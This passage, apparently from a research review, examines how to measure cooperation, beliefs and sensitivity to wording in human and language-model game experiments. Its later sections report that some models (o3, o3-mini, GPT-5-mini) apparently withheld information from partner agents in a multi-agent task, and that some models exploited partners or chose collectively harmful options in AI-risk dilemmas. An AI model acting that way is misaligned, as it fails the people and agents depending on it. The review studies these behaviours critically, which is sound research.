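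The method suits language models, because a researcher can replace the numbers in a prompt without changing any other word and run the game hundreds of times in fresh contexts. If the prompt tells a model to maximise its own points, its response to changes in its own payoffs reveals little about its disposition. Its response to changes in the partner's payoffs, with its own held constant, would reveal more. The 10 percent bonus that got some of Yadav and colleagues' models to share information changed each model's own reward, so it showed that incentives could move those models, but not that they gave weight to the group's revenue. Some of the new payoffs should make cooperation the better choice for the player, which would expose a model that only repeats a memorised answer.

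## Is the player unwilling, or does it expect to be let down?

A player who cares about her partner's gain may still defect if she thinks he will defect too. A researcher can't learn what she expects by changing the payoffs, but can ask her or design the game so that her expectations no longer matter.

### How much doubt is enough

In the stag hunt described earlier, going for the stag is worthwhile only for a hunter who is more than about 55 percent sure of her partner. More generally, if she gains g when he joins her and loses l when he does not, compared with hunting hares, the threshold is

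l / (g + l).

If the loss in that game were 3 instead of 1.2, with the gain still at 1, she would need to be 75 percent sure.

The threshold rises quickly in larger groups. Suppose five hunters must all take part, and each decides independently with the same probability of turning up. A hunter then needs to think each of the other four is at least 86 percent likely to come. At 80 percent each, the chance that all four come is only 41 percent.

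Doubt can matter in the same way in a prisoner's dilemma. The reciprocator from the earlier example earns 3 euros from mutual cooperation but values it at 5.5, which is more than the 5 euros she could get by exploiting a cooperator. For her the game is a stag hunt, and she does better by cooperating if she thinks her partner is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate. An egoist does better by defecting whatever she expects her partner to do. To tell them apart, a researcher has to find out what each would do if she knew her partner's choice.

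### The strategy method, step by step

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, did this using the public goods game, with groups of four, 20 tokens per player and an MPCR of 0.4. Their 44 students in Zurich first answered ten control questions. Each student then made an ordinary contribution without knowing what the others would give, and also filled in a 21-row table stating how much they would contribute if the others gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20.

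After everyone had finished, a die throw picked one member of each group to contribute according to her table, while the other three gave their ordinary contributions. In the paper's example, those three give 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6. The fourth player's table lists 5 for that average, so she gives 5 and the pot holds 23. Since nobody knew in advance whose table would count or which row would apply, every entry could cost real money. The students played only once, so they could not gain later by appearing cooperative.

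Someone who fears that others will let her down can write low numbers in the rows where others give little and high numbers where they give a lot. Distrust cannot explain zeros in all 21 rows, because she knows in each row what the others have given. Fischbacher and colleagues classed the 13 students (30 percent) who entered only zeros as free riders. Another 22 (50 percent) were conditional cooperators, six matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more, and three showed other patterns.

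Most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others did. Only four matched the others exactly, and 12 percent of the entries in conditional cooperators' tables were above the others' average.

The tables measure willingness imperfectly. Free riders, who had written only zeros in their tables, still gave an average of 2 tokens in their ordinary contributions. Fischbacher and colleagues note that a selfish player might contribute if she expects the player with the table to respond generously. But if that player matches the others exactly, an extra token returns at most 0.8 tokens to the giver, so she would still lose money. Some conditional cooperators may also be confused, since many people fill in similar tables even when their groupmates are computers.

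### Predicting contributions from tables and beliefs

A table shows what a person would give at each level of giving by others. To predict what she will do in an ordinary game, we also need to know what she expects others to give. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, collected both from 140 students. The students filled in the table and played ten rounds of the ordinary game, with new groups drawn at random each round. In every round they guessed the average contribution of their three groupmates, earning 3 points for an exact guess, 2 if they were one token off, and 1 if they were two off. Half the sessions began with the table and half with the ten rounds, and the order made no significant difference to the tables. Based on the tables, 55 percent of the students were conditional cooperators and 23 percent were free riders.

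Suppose a student's table says 4 tokens when others give 8, and she expects them to give 8. Her predicted contribution is 4. Leaving out the 10 percent of students whose tables fitted no type, Fischbacher and Gächter found that actual contributions were close to

0.44 × predicted contribution + 0.55 × belief − 0.32.

The formula gives this student a contribution of 5.8 tokens, between the 4 in her table and the 8 she expects from others. If the tables had predicted behaviour perfectly, the weight on the prediction would have been 1 and the weight on the belief 0. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that students may have given extra early on to keep others hopeful. In the last five rounds, the weight on the prediction rose to 0.61 and the weight on the belief fell to 0.38. Some students may have chosen a contribution first and then reported a belief to match it, which would also make beliefs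 look more influential.

Students revised their beliefs gradually. The new belief was about 0.42 times what the others had just given, plus 0.57 times the old belief, plus 0.12. A student who expected 10 tokens and saw the others give 6 would expect about 8.3 in the next round.

Fischbacher and Gächter used these results to simulate the decline in contributions. When they assumed that everyone gave exactly what they expected the others to give, contributions stayed near the opening level of 8 tokens, even with the belief updating observed in the experiment. When they kept that updating but used the students' actual tables, contributions fell much as they had in the experiment. They fell because the average table was roughly 0.96 + 0.43 × the others' contribution. If everyone followed it and expected the others to repeat their last contribution, giving would drop from 8 tokens to 4.4, then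 2.8, then 2.1, and settle at about 1.7. The real decline was slower, because students changed their beliefs gradually and gave more than their tables implied.

Near the end of such a game, a conditional cooperator who expects others to give nothing behaves just like a free rider. Contributions can decline without free riders, although free riders speed the decline. The simulations show that partial matching is enough to produce it, but they do not rule out other causes. In Burton-Chellew and Guérin's experiment, contributions also fell in groups whose members saw only their own earnings.

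### Paying for an honest forecast

Researchers often pay for accurate forecasts so that players take the question seriously. To elicit a probability, they commonly use the quadratic scoring rule. If a player reports a chance r that her partner will cooperate, she receives 1 − (1 − r)² euros if he does and 1 − r² if he does not. If she believes the chance is p, her expected payment is highest when r = p, and a false report costs her (p − r)² euros on average. A player who believes 60 percent expects 76 cents if she says so and 75 cents if she says 50 percent, so she loses very little by telling a small lie.

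A player who dislikes risk may use her forecast as insurance. Suppose she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that her partner will join her, and she goes for the stag. If he stays with the hares, a report of 40 percent would pay her 84 cents, compared with 64 cents for an honest report. She gives up 4 cents on average for this protection, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that she went for the stag despite expecting to be let down. Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010), in *Belief elicitation in experiments*, found that this kind of hedging was not a major problem unless the opportunity to hedge was very prominent. A researcher can remove most of the temptation by paying each player for either her choice or her forecast, picked at random. Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014), in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, review the main methods and their assumptions.

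Asking people for a forecast may also change how they play, and experiments have found effects in both directions. According to Wilcox and Feltovich's *Thinking Like a Game Theorist*, Croson (2000) found that people contributed less to a public good when she asked for their beliefs. Wilcox and Feltovich did not find this in a similar experiment, and none of the small differences between the two designs fully explained why. Gächter and Renner (2010), in *The effects of (incentivized) belief elicitation in public goods experiments*, found that people tended to contribute more when they were rewarded for accurate beliefs than when they were asked without a reward or not asked at all. The rewards also made beliefs more accurate. An experiment therefore needs a comparison group that makes the same choices without forecasting.

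### Does the expectation cause the choice?

People who cooperate usually say that they expect others to cooperate, but their choice may shape that expectation rather than result from it.

Players who cooperate can rationally expect more cooperation from others than players who defect do, even if those expectations didn't influence their choices. Suppose a player considers every share of cooperators from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. If she treats her own choice as one example of how people behave, then by probability theory she should forecast 67 percent cooperation if she cooperates and 33 percent if she defects.

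Bauer and Wolff (2018) found that the beliefs people reported depended on how they were asked. In some cases people reported beliefs that resembled their own behaviour, which is known as consensus bias. When they thought about what their particular counterpart was doing, they fitted the reported belief to the action they had already taken. Bauer and Wolff suspect that there may be no "innocent" way of asking that yields unbiased beliefs. They also warn that ignoring these biases typically makes people look more strategic than they are, because a belief made up to justify an action will fit that action.

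To find out whether beliefs cause choices, a researcher has to change the beliefs from outside. Costa-Gomes, Huck and Weizsäcker (2010), in *Beliefs and actions in the trust game*, proposed doing this with an instrumental variable, which here means something that changes a player's belief and affects her choice only through that belief. In a trust game, one player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the receiver decides how much to return. A researcher could randomly add 2 euros to the returned amount or subtract 2, and tell only the sender which it will be. The sender's forecast of what she will get back then changes for a reason unrelated to her character. If her forecast is 4 euros higher when money is added than when it is subtracted, and she sends 2 euros more, then each extra euro she expects leads her to send 50 cents more.

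Changing players' beliefs about cooperation itself, without also changing their willingness to cooperate, is harder. Telling players that 70 percent of earlier participants cooperated raises their forecasts, but it may also suggest that cooperating is the proper thing to do. Giving the game a friendly name is similarly ambiguous, because the name could make players more willing to cooperate or make them expect more cooperation from their partners. Having the players move one after the other helps to separate these effects, because the second player already knows what the first has done. If the name changes how second players respond to a cooperator, it must affect something other than their forecast of the first player's move. If it matters only when players move at the same time, it more likely works by changing beliefs.

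### Conditional cooperation in language models

Researchers can use the strategy method on a language model by stating the others' average contribution in the prompt. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) did this with Qwen 2.5, an older family of models that anyone can download, using eleven averages between 0 and 20 tokens, 20 times each. Teo then measured how much more a model gave for each extra token the others gave. This slope rose with model size, from 0.12–0.23 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.25–0.34 at 7 billion and 0.47–0.70 at 32 billion. The ranges reflect different settings for the randomness of the replies.

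Teo compares the largest model's slope with a range of 0.5 to 0.7 for human conditional cooperators. The average slope in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment, which included free riders, was 0.43. Whether the largest model resembles people therefore depends on whether the comparison group includes free riders.

In the repeated game, contributions by students in St. Gallen had fallen by 0.91 tokens a round. The models' average contributions rose slightly at every size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round. Teo concludes that the models are static "level-k" players. In level-k theory, a level-0 player does not reason strategically, and a player at each higher level chooses the best response to the level below. "Static" means that a model keeps its starting level and does not revise its beliefs as the game goes on.

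Level-k reasoning describes conditional cooperation poorly. If a level-1 player wants to earn as much as possible, her best response to any contribution is to give nothing, and the same is true at every higher level. A steeper slope shows that a model responds more strongly to others' contributions, which might reflect fairness or imitation, but it is not a sign of deeper reasoning about its own earnings.

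The lack of a decline is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose each copy of a model gives 6 tokens plus half of what it expects from the others. If a group of these copies started at 10 tokens each, contributions would rise towards 12 even if every copy revised its forecast after each round.

The end of the game provides better evidence for Teo's view. The instruction-tuned version of the largest model gave 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens per round when the game had no fixed end than when it did. But when told it was the last round, the model still gave its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings. Teo takes this to mean that the model reacts to the type of game without working out what follows from the current round. A generous model might also give in the last round, but we would not expect a fixed end to change its giving so much.

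These results come from a single-author working draft that tested one family of models, which newer systems have since overtaken. Teo also cites a 2026 benchmark of 25 models that did defect in the last round. Because the prompts stated what the others gave, the slopes don't show what the models would have expected without being told.

Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart (2026), in *Exploit or conform?*, gave three newer models different information, namely the share of a community that thought it was good to cooperate. One of their games was Snowdrift, in which either player can pay 1.50 dollars to give each of them 3 dollars, and they split the cost if both cooperate. Mutual cooperation earns each player 2.25 dollars, defecting against a cooperator earns 3, cooperating alone earns 1.50, and mutual defection earns nothing. A player who wants to earn the most should therefore cooperate if she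 thinks her partner's chance of cooperating is below two thirds, and defect if she thinks it is higher. Doubt about the partner favors cooperation here, whereas in a stag hunt it favors defection.

When the prompt described only the game and the community's views, the models generally cooperated less as support for cooperation grew, as we would expect if they used those views to predict the partner's move and then took advantage of it. When the prompt also told the models to care about conforming and being consistent, cooperation generally rose with community support. The same level of support can evidently work as a forecast or as a norm, depending on the rest of the prompt. A researcher who wants to change only a model's forecast should therefore tell it how this particular partner behaves, for example with a record of past moves, and leave out what anyone thinks is right.

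### What people expect from language models

People's expectations about the models they play with also affect how they play. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students choose a number between 0 and 100 in groups of three. The player closest to two thirds of the group's average won 3 pounds, and ties split the prize. Everyone choosing zero is a Nash equilibrium, but people usually choose much higher numbers because they do not expect others to reason that far.

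The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 when their two opponents were ChatGPT and Claude. The share choosing zero rose from 4 to 15 percent. When the eleven students who chose zero against the models were asked why, six mentioned the models' ability to reason, and four said they expected the models to cooperate by choosing zero so that everyone could share the prize.

The evidence that people expect cooperation therefore rests on four written answers. The evidence that they expect rationality is a little stronger, but every student played against people first and may have understood the game better by the time they played against the models. Without the one session that began with this version of the game, the average difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

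The students who chose zero because they expected the models to do the same were wrong about the models, which both chose 50, but they still won. The average of 0, 50 and 50 is 33.3, so the target is 22.2, which is closer to zero than to 50. Any number below 50 would have won. The result of a game can therefore make a mistaken belief look accurate, which is another reason to ask for beliefs directly.

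### What a model's forecast can show

A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it. If it chooses to hunt hares and then has to predict its partner's move, it may predict that the partner will hunt hares too, simply because that makes its own choice look sensible. If the researcher asks for the forecast first, the forecast may influence the move. Human players pose a similar problem, but a researcher can test a model in ways that would be impossible with a person.

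As with comprehension questions, the researcher can copy the model's context just before a move, then have one copy make the move and another give only a forecast, so that neither answer can influence the other. In further copies, the researcher can insert a move the model did not make and then ask for a forecast. Suppose the model predicts a 30 percent chance of cooperation after "hare" and 80 percent after "stag", although the partner's record is the same. The forecast then depends on the model's own move, and we should not use it to explain that move.

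Such a shift would be reasonable if the partner were another copy of the same model, because the model's own choice would then be good evidence of what the partner will do. The researcher should therefore test the model with a partner whose behaviour is unrelated to the model's, such as a program that cooperates with a fixed probability.

The next step is to change the partner's record and see whether forecasts and moves change together. In the stag hunt with a threshold of 55 percent, a model that wants the stag and acts on its forecasts should hunt hares when it forecasts a 30 percent chance of cooperation and hunt the stag when it forecasts 80 percent. If it still hunts hares when it forecasts 90 percent, doubt about its partner does not explain the refusal. It may not be using its forecast, or it may have some other reason to avoid the stag.

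Promising a model points for accurate forecasts does not solve the problem, since the promise is just another instruction in the prompt. But the researcher can compare the model's forecasts with how often partners cooperated. If the forecasts are accurate and predict its moves in new games, they are useful for diagnosis. They still would not prove that the network used them when choosing its moves, and the same caution applies to the forecasts that models write in crisis simulations.

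## Does a language model respond to the payoffs or to the wording?

A language model's training data includes many accounts of the prisoner's dilemma. Some explain that a rational player defects, and others praise cooperation. A model that repeats one of these answers shows neither strategic competence nor a cooperative disposition, because it would choose the same way if the payoffs were different. It could even correctly answer questions about the payoffs and then ignore them when choosing.

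Wording affects people too. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Liberman, Samuels and Ross in which people's cooperation in the same prisoner's dilemma depended on whether its name suggested a community or a market. But a model may have memorized the game, its usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the textbook solution, while few laboratory subjects know all three beforehand.

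### Removing the cues

Researchers can change or remove the familiar cues one at a time. Each change rules out a different shortcut.

| Change to the prompt | What it rules out | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the game's name | An answer the model recalls by name | The labels or numbers may give the game away |
| Call the options "circle" and "square" | A reaction to the words "cooperate" and "defect" | The model may favour one of the new labels |
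| Reverse the order of the options | A habit of choosing whichever comes first | The model may still know the game |
| Double every payoff and add 1 | Memory of the exact numbers | The order of the payoffs is unchanged |
| Draw the payoffs at random | One stock answer for every game | A wrong choice may be an arithmetic error |
| Tell a new story around the same payoffs | An answer tied to one description | The story may change what the player cares about |

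Doubling the payoffs and adding 1 turns 5, 3, 1 and 0 into 11, 7, 3 and 1. Defection still dominates, and Rapoport's index K is still 0.4. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that, for five models in one repeated game, multiplying all payoffs by the same factor shifted cooperation by up to 64 percentage points, in opposite directions for different models. These shifts do not fit well with the explanation that a more careful player might respond to the larger differences between payoffs.

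*CHBench* (2025), a test of strategic reasoning, argues that classic games pose no risk of leakage from training data because each is a class of games, not a single instance. This is a fair point about memorised numbers, but the name "prisoner's dilemma" and the word "defect" apply to the whole class, so a model that had learned an answer tied to those words would carry it over to new payoffs.

A model may choose an option because the prompt lists it first, which is easy to overlook. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, had small open models play 100 rounds without naming the game, and called the options blue and yellow. Qwen 2.5 7B chose blue, the cooperative colour, in every round, and Gemma 7B did so about 90 percent of the time. Both figures barely changed when the prompt said that the partner would vary, although people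 in the experiment that Gao and Raffo imitated cooperated half as often when their partners varied. The models may lean strongly towards cooperation, but blue also came first in the prompt. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) lists the effect of option order as an unresolved question about its own main experiment, in which option A always came before option B. If half the runs had used the reverse order, a model that always picks the first option would have cooperated exactly half the time.

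### The same game in a different story

Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, ran one of the first large tests of story framing, using three models that are now long out of date. They ran each combination of four games and five settings, such as a meeting of chief executives or a chat between friends, 300 times. One of the games was the prisoner's delight, in which cooperating is the dominant strategy. The table shows the cooperation rates for two of the settings, in percent, which Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues later read off the published charts.

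| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, business | Prisoner's dilemma, friends | Prisoner's delight, business | Prisoner's delight, friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9 | 32 | 19 | 43 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| LLaMa-2 | 3 | 91 | 86 | 100 |

In the business setting, GPT-4 chose the dominant strategy in both games, so it was responding to the payoffs. In the friends setting, it cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs. GPT-3.5 changed least between the two settings, but it also usually turned down cooperation in the prisoner's delight, where cooperating earned it more. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues therefore treat robustness to wording as separate from competence, since a model that ignores the game can also give stable answers.

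GPT-4's switch may be reasonable, since concern for a friend can be a good reason to cooperate. But Lorè and Heydari found that GPT-4 often justified its choice among friends by the long-term relationship, even though the description of the game ruled that out. One could test whether a model is responding to the wording by keeping the friends in the story and changing the payoffs so that the friendly-sounding option leaves both of them worse off. A model that still chose that option would be responding to the wording rather than the payoffs.

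*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used far more varied stories, including 490 prisoner's dilemmas about risks from AI. In one, a defence minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and accelerating their development. Claude 4.5 Opus chose the action with the best total result in 98 percent of the dilemmas and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2 percent. As a check, 28 stories contained no conflict of interest, and all 15 models got at least 96 percent of these right. Grok could evidently follow simple stories, so its choices in the dilemmas look deliberate. Claude's score is harder to interpret because "limit" also sounds like the responsible answer, and a model that always picked the responsible-sounding option would do well on both kinds of story.

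### When "cooperate" becomes "circle"

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) removed the cues step by step. They tested Llama-3 with 8 or 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 32 or 72 billion, four open models well behind the current frontier. Two copies of a model played the usual prisoner's dilemma for 50 rounds and could see the earlier moves. Each copy was told in the prompt to be rational and to maximise its own cumulative payoff "over many rounds". In the direct version, the model had to answer with one word.

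With direct prompting, the three larger models cooperated in every round of every run, while Llama-8B cooperated in only 2 percent of rounds. But the prompt included the line "Nash: both defect, but mutual cooperation is Pareto optimal", meaning that both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos noticed that a model could just follow this statement, so they removed it and made further changes. The table shows how often the first player cooperated, in percent. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above.

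| Prompt | Llama-8B | Llama-70B | Qwen-32B | Qwen-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No statement of the equilibrium | 3 | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| No name for the game | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Payoffs doubled, plus 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Labels "circle" and "square" | 72 | 52 | 36 | 47 |

Removing the statement changed little. The larger models kept cooperating until the words "cooperate" and "defect" were removed, and then played a noisy mixture of the two moves. Llama-8B's apparently skilful defection depended on the game's name. It cooperated half the time when the same payoffs were presented as an unnamed task.

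Lekeas and Stamatopoulos made these changes only in the direct version. When they let the models reason step by step about the original game, Llama-70B almost always defected, and the two Qwen models cooperated in at most about 15 and 22 percent of rounds on average. The prompt still stated the equilibrium, so the models may have worked out that defection was better, or they may have followed that statement.

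The larger models also may not have been playing badly. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos measure play against the equilibrium of a single round, but the prompt asked for a high total over many rounds. Over 50 rounds, two copies that always cooperate earn 150 points each, while two that always defect earn 50 each. The larger models also adjusted to their partners, as a patient, self-interested player could. When one of them played Llama-8B, both soon defected, and the larger model cooperated in at most about three of the 50 rounds. With partners that kept cooperating, it cooperated throughout.

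### Random payoffs

To test whether the models could play well without familiar cues, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos generated 48 two-player games with random payoffs and randomly assigned the labels "circle" and "square" to the options. They scored play by Nash distance, which measures how far the frequencies of the two players' choices are from the nearest equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma, it ranges from 0 if both always defect to 2 if both always cooperate.

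Play came within 0.1 of an equilibrium in 42 percent of the games for Qwen-72B, 17 percent for Qwen-32B, 8 percent for Llama-8B and none for Llama-70B. This test is strict, since two players who each cooperate in more than 5 percent of rounds in a dilemma fail it. In 12 of the games, the only equilibrium requires both players to randomise in particular proportions, and no model passed any of these in the main runs. Qwen-72B passed 20 of the other 36 games, and did best where both players had a dominant strategy and equilibrium play was also good for the pair.

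Six of the 48 games were social dilemmas. As first player in these six, the three larger models cooperated between 0 and 39 percent of the time, although they had always cooperated in the named game. The wording probably explains much of the drop, but the payoffs differed too. K was between 0.13 and 0.33 for the first player in the six dilemmas, compared with 0.4 in the original game, so the payoffs gave less reason to cooperate. A cleaner comparison would use random payoffs that keep K at 0.4.

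### Reading and changing the choice inside the model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts a long list of numbers. The last layer's numbers determine how likely each next word is. A technique called the logit lens translates the numbers from an earlier layer into words as if that layer were the last. This shows which next words the model favors partway through.

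In the first three quarters of Llama-8B's 32 layers, the reading favoured "defect". The leaning towards "cooperate" then rose to 95 percent and fell to 39 percent in the last layer. Llama-70B had a similar late rise but ended at 82 percent, and Qwen-72B ended at 59 percent. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call the rise a cooperative override. It did not appear with neutral labels. They also found it in the version of Llama-8B not yet trained to follow instructions, and suggest that the model picked it up from human writing.

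Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then changed the choice directly in Llama-8B. A steering direction is a pattern in the model's internal numbers, usually found by comparing the averages for two sets of prompts. By fixing how strongly one direction was present in a single layer, they could move the probability of "cooperate" smoothly from 0 to 93 percent while the model still wrote fluent text. Random directions had only erratic effects. This is good evidence that the direction influences the choice, but when they repeated the procedure on new prompts, they got a quite different direction, which had much less effect in the same test.

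The layer readings give weaker support to the idea that the model first finds the equilibrium and then overrides it. The prompts included a history of both players repeatedly defecting, so the early leaning towards "defect" may simply come from that history. With neutral labels, the final reading did follow whichever action filled the history. The readings also changed little when Lekeas and Stamatopoulos removed the game's name, although Llama-8B's behaviour changed a great deal.

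Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also report that the final readings rank the three models in the same order as their behaviour with step-by-step reasoning. They treat Llama-70B's Nash distance of 0 as full cooperation, but on their scale it means that both copies defected. Llama-70B had the strongest final leaning towards cooperation but cooperated least after reasoning.

### Hidden skill or missing skill?

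Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's experiments show that certain words can make the models cooperate, but not that the models have a strategic skill that the words suppress. They conclude that "a word-triggered circuit rather than missing competence" keeps the models from equilibrium play, which implies that the models should play well once the trigger words are gone. Only Qwen-72B came close to doing so, and only in the simpler games. Llama-70B did not reach an equilibrium in any of the 48 games, and Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report that no model showed general skill at equilibrium play.

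Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, found a similar gap in a different kind of game. They report that Qwen3.5-9B, another small model, answered textbook games perfectly. On unnamed zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, it came close to an equilibrium in 34 percent of games with two options per player, 18 percent with three and 2 percent with five. These figures count the best of four attempts. A simple rule that picks the option with the best worst case succeeded in 72 percent of the two-option games. Finding the right proportions for random play is harder than noticing that defection always gives a higher payoff, so the model might still manage a plain prisoner's dilemma. After training on solved games with two and three options, its success with five rose to 61 percent,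 so at least some of the skill could be taught.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) uses tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas to argue that language models genuinely reason. It acknowledges that the models know the literature on the game well, but argues that they faced situations too new to have memorised, had distinct styles, and wrote explanations that adapted to their opponents. The new situations are the best evidence of the three, because different training could produce different styles, and a model's explanation may not describe what determined its move.

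Stronger models do better on unfamiliar games. *GENSTRAT* (2026) used newly generated betting games in which players hold private information, so a model could not have memorised them. In the 27 games that the researchers had solved, the frontier models earned as much as equilibrium play would, while weaker models lost to it. The frontier models can evidently use payoffs they have never seen. But the games are zero-sum and players cannot gain by cooperating, so a model that plays them well might still give a stock answer to a prompt containing the words "prisoner's dilemma".

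## How can willingness be measured with skill held fixed?

Helping someone often takes several steps, and a mistake in any of them can look like a refusal to help. If a clerk needs a colleague's file for her report, she has to ask the right person, he has to send it, and she has to finish the report. Counting finished reports won't show whether he refused to share or she forgot to ask. *COOP² (2026)* notes that most evaluations of groups of language-model agents treat cooperation as an implicit part of final task success, so they have the same problem.

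Researchers can separate the steps by having software do one of them perfectly. Suppose agents ask for what they need 60 percent of the time, answer requests 50 percent of the time, and hand in 90 percent of the work they could finish. If the steps are independent, the agents complete 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 27 percent, of their tasks. This rises to 45 percent if software does all the asking, and to 54 percent if it does all the answering. Dividing the original completion rate by each new one gives the agents' own rate at the automated step, since 27/45 is 0.6 and 27/54 is 0.5. Willingness to help mainly affects the answering step, so it should show most clearly when software does the asking.

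### Automating one side of the exchange

Yadav and colleagues applied this idea to the ten-agent task described earlier. They divided 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, among the agents and gave each agent two tasks at a time. Each task required four pieces, earned 10,000 dollars for the agent that submitted it, and was then replaced by a new one. A public directory listed who held what. In each of 20 rounds, an agent could make requests, send pieces and submit finished tasks without limit or charge, and it kept a copy of whatever it sent.

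The best policy for the group is to ask every holder for the missing pieces, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A task takes two rounds this way, so ten agents with two tasks each should finish about 200 tasks. A program that followed the policy averaged slightly more, 204, because pieces spread through the group and agents sometimes already held what a new task needed. Yadav and colleagues used 204 as the ceiling.

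In the Auto-Request condition, software asked every listed holder for each missing piece in every round, and the models decided whether to send it. In the Auto-Fulfill condition, software truthfully answered every request, and the models decided what to ask for and when to submit. Yadav and colleagues attributed a shortfall in Auto-Request to unwillingness and a shortfall in Auto-Fulfill to a lack of skill. The table shows output as a percentage of the ceiling for eight models, all now well behind the frontier.

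| Model | Baseline | Auto-Fulfill | Auto-Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9 | 94.9 | 15.2 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 92.1 | 17.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 95.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 14.4 | 30.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 75.5 | 70.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5 | 25.6 | 86.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 80.3 | 90.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9 | 89.2 | 99.1 |

Gemini-2.5-Pro nearly reached the ceiling when software made the requests, so it evidently sent almost everything its partners needed. GPT-4.1-mini finished only 14 percent of the possible tasks even when every request succeeded, which suggests it lacked skill. o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini did very well when software answered their requests but badly when they had to answer requests themselves. Yadav and colleagues concluded that these three models understood the task but withheld information.

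They also compared baseline output with scores from Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. The correlation was 0.16, and they concluded that capability does not predict cooperation. But with only eight models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.61 to 0.78, so the data are consistent with a strong correlation in either direction. Baseline output also depends on skill, so it is a poor measure of cooperation.

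### Does automatic asking isolate willingness?

If software takes over the asking and nothing else changes, output cannot fall. Yet o3-mini finished about 103 tasks when it wrote its own requests and about 35 when software wrote them. Dividing one rate by the other, as in the example with the clerks, would imply that o3-mini originally asked for 293 percent of what it needed. The figure for GPT-5-mini is 208 percent, so the automation must have changed something else in how these two models behaved. o3's output also fell slightly, but by less than the variation between its runs.

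Yadav and colleagues' appendix gives more detail on the three models.

| | o3-mini, baseline | o3-mini, Auto-Request | GPT-5-mini, baseline | GPT-5-mini, Auto-Request | o3, baseline | o3, Auto-Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response rate (percent) | 94.6 | 76.5 | 45.4 | 65.0 | 60.1 | 61.7 |
| Completable tasks submitted (percent) | 95.4 | 60.7 | 95.1 | 70.5 | 44.6 | 42.6 |
| Messages per finished task | 4.4 | 23.3 | 10.6 | 21.5 | 29.0 | 37.4 |

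GPT-5-mini's response rate rose when software made the requests, but its output halved. All three models also failed to submit many tasks for which they already held every piece. They knew how to submit them, since they submitted nearly all such tasks in the Auto-Fulfill condition. Submitting a task paid the agent and helped the group, so both selfish and cooperative agents had reason to do it. Unwillingness to share therefore can't explain this part of the shortfall.

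The models may have had too much to do in each turn. From the figures in the table, o3-mini's groups exchanged roughly 450 messages per run at baseline and 800 with automatic requests. Poor answering caused some of the increase, because the software repeated its request every round until the piece arrived. Gemini-2.5-Pro's groups exchanged about 630 messages with automatic requests and did almost perfectly, so the load was manageable for at least one model.

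Automation may also have removed a reason to share. An agent that writes its own requests can offer something in return, and several exchanges are swaps in the sample of an agent's history that Yadav and colleagues print. Automated requests for a piece include no such offer. A model that shares to get something back would then share less, even though its attitude to the group had not changed.

The response rate is also hard to interpret. It includes pieces that nobody asked for, so it can exceed 100 percent, and unsolicited gifts can hide unanswered requests. The appendix also compares short and long games, using what appear to be the same baseline runs of o3-mini (the numbers of tasks and messages match), but there the response rate is 70.5 percent instead of 94.6. If the lower figure is the better measure, o3-mini often withheld pieces or overlooked requests at baseline too, and automatic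 requests did not make it less responsive.

Sending information also takes some skill. An agent had to name the right recipient, write the exact name of each piece and copy its value. A stricter test would have software submit the tasks as well as make the requests, leaving agents only the sending. It would also vary the number of requests and, in a separate clerical exercise, ask each model to send listed pieces to listed agents. If a model did the exercise reliably but ignored similar requests during the game, unwillingness would be a much better explanation.

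Yadav and colleagues also doubled the group to 20 agents, which hurt some models, DeepSeek-R1 most of all, but caused no general collapse. They reported a collapse in the share of completable tasks that agents submitted, for example from 99.8 to 73.2 percent for Gemini-2.5-Pro, but their figures for 20 agents match a different quantity, the number of finished tasks divided by 400, the approximate maximum. Measured that way at both group sizes, Gemini-2.5-Pro drops from 80.5 to 73.2 percent and o3 rises from 17.2 to 18.4 percent.

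### An explicit protocol, a bonus and hidden rankings

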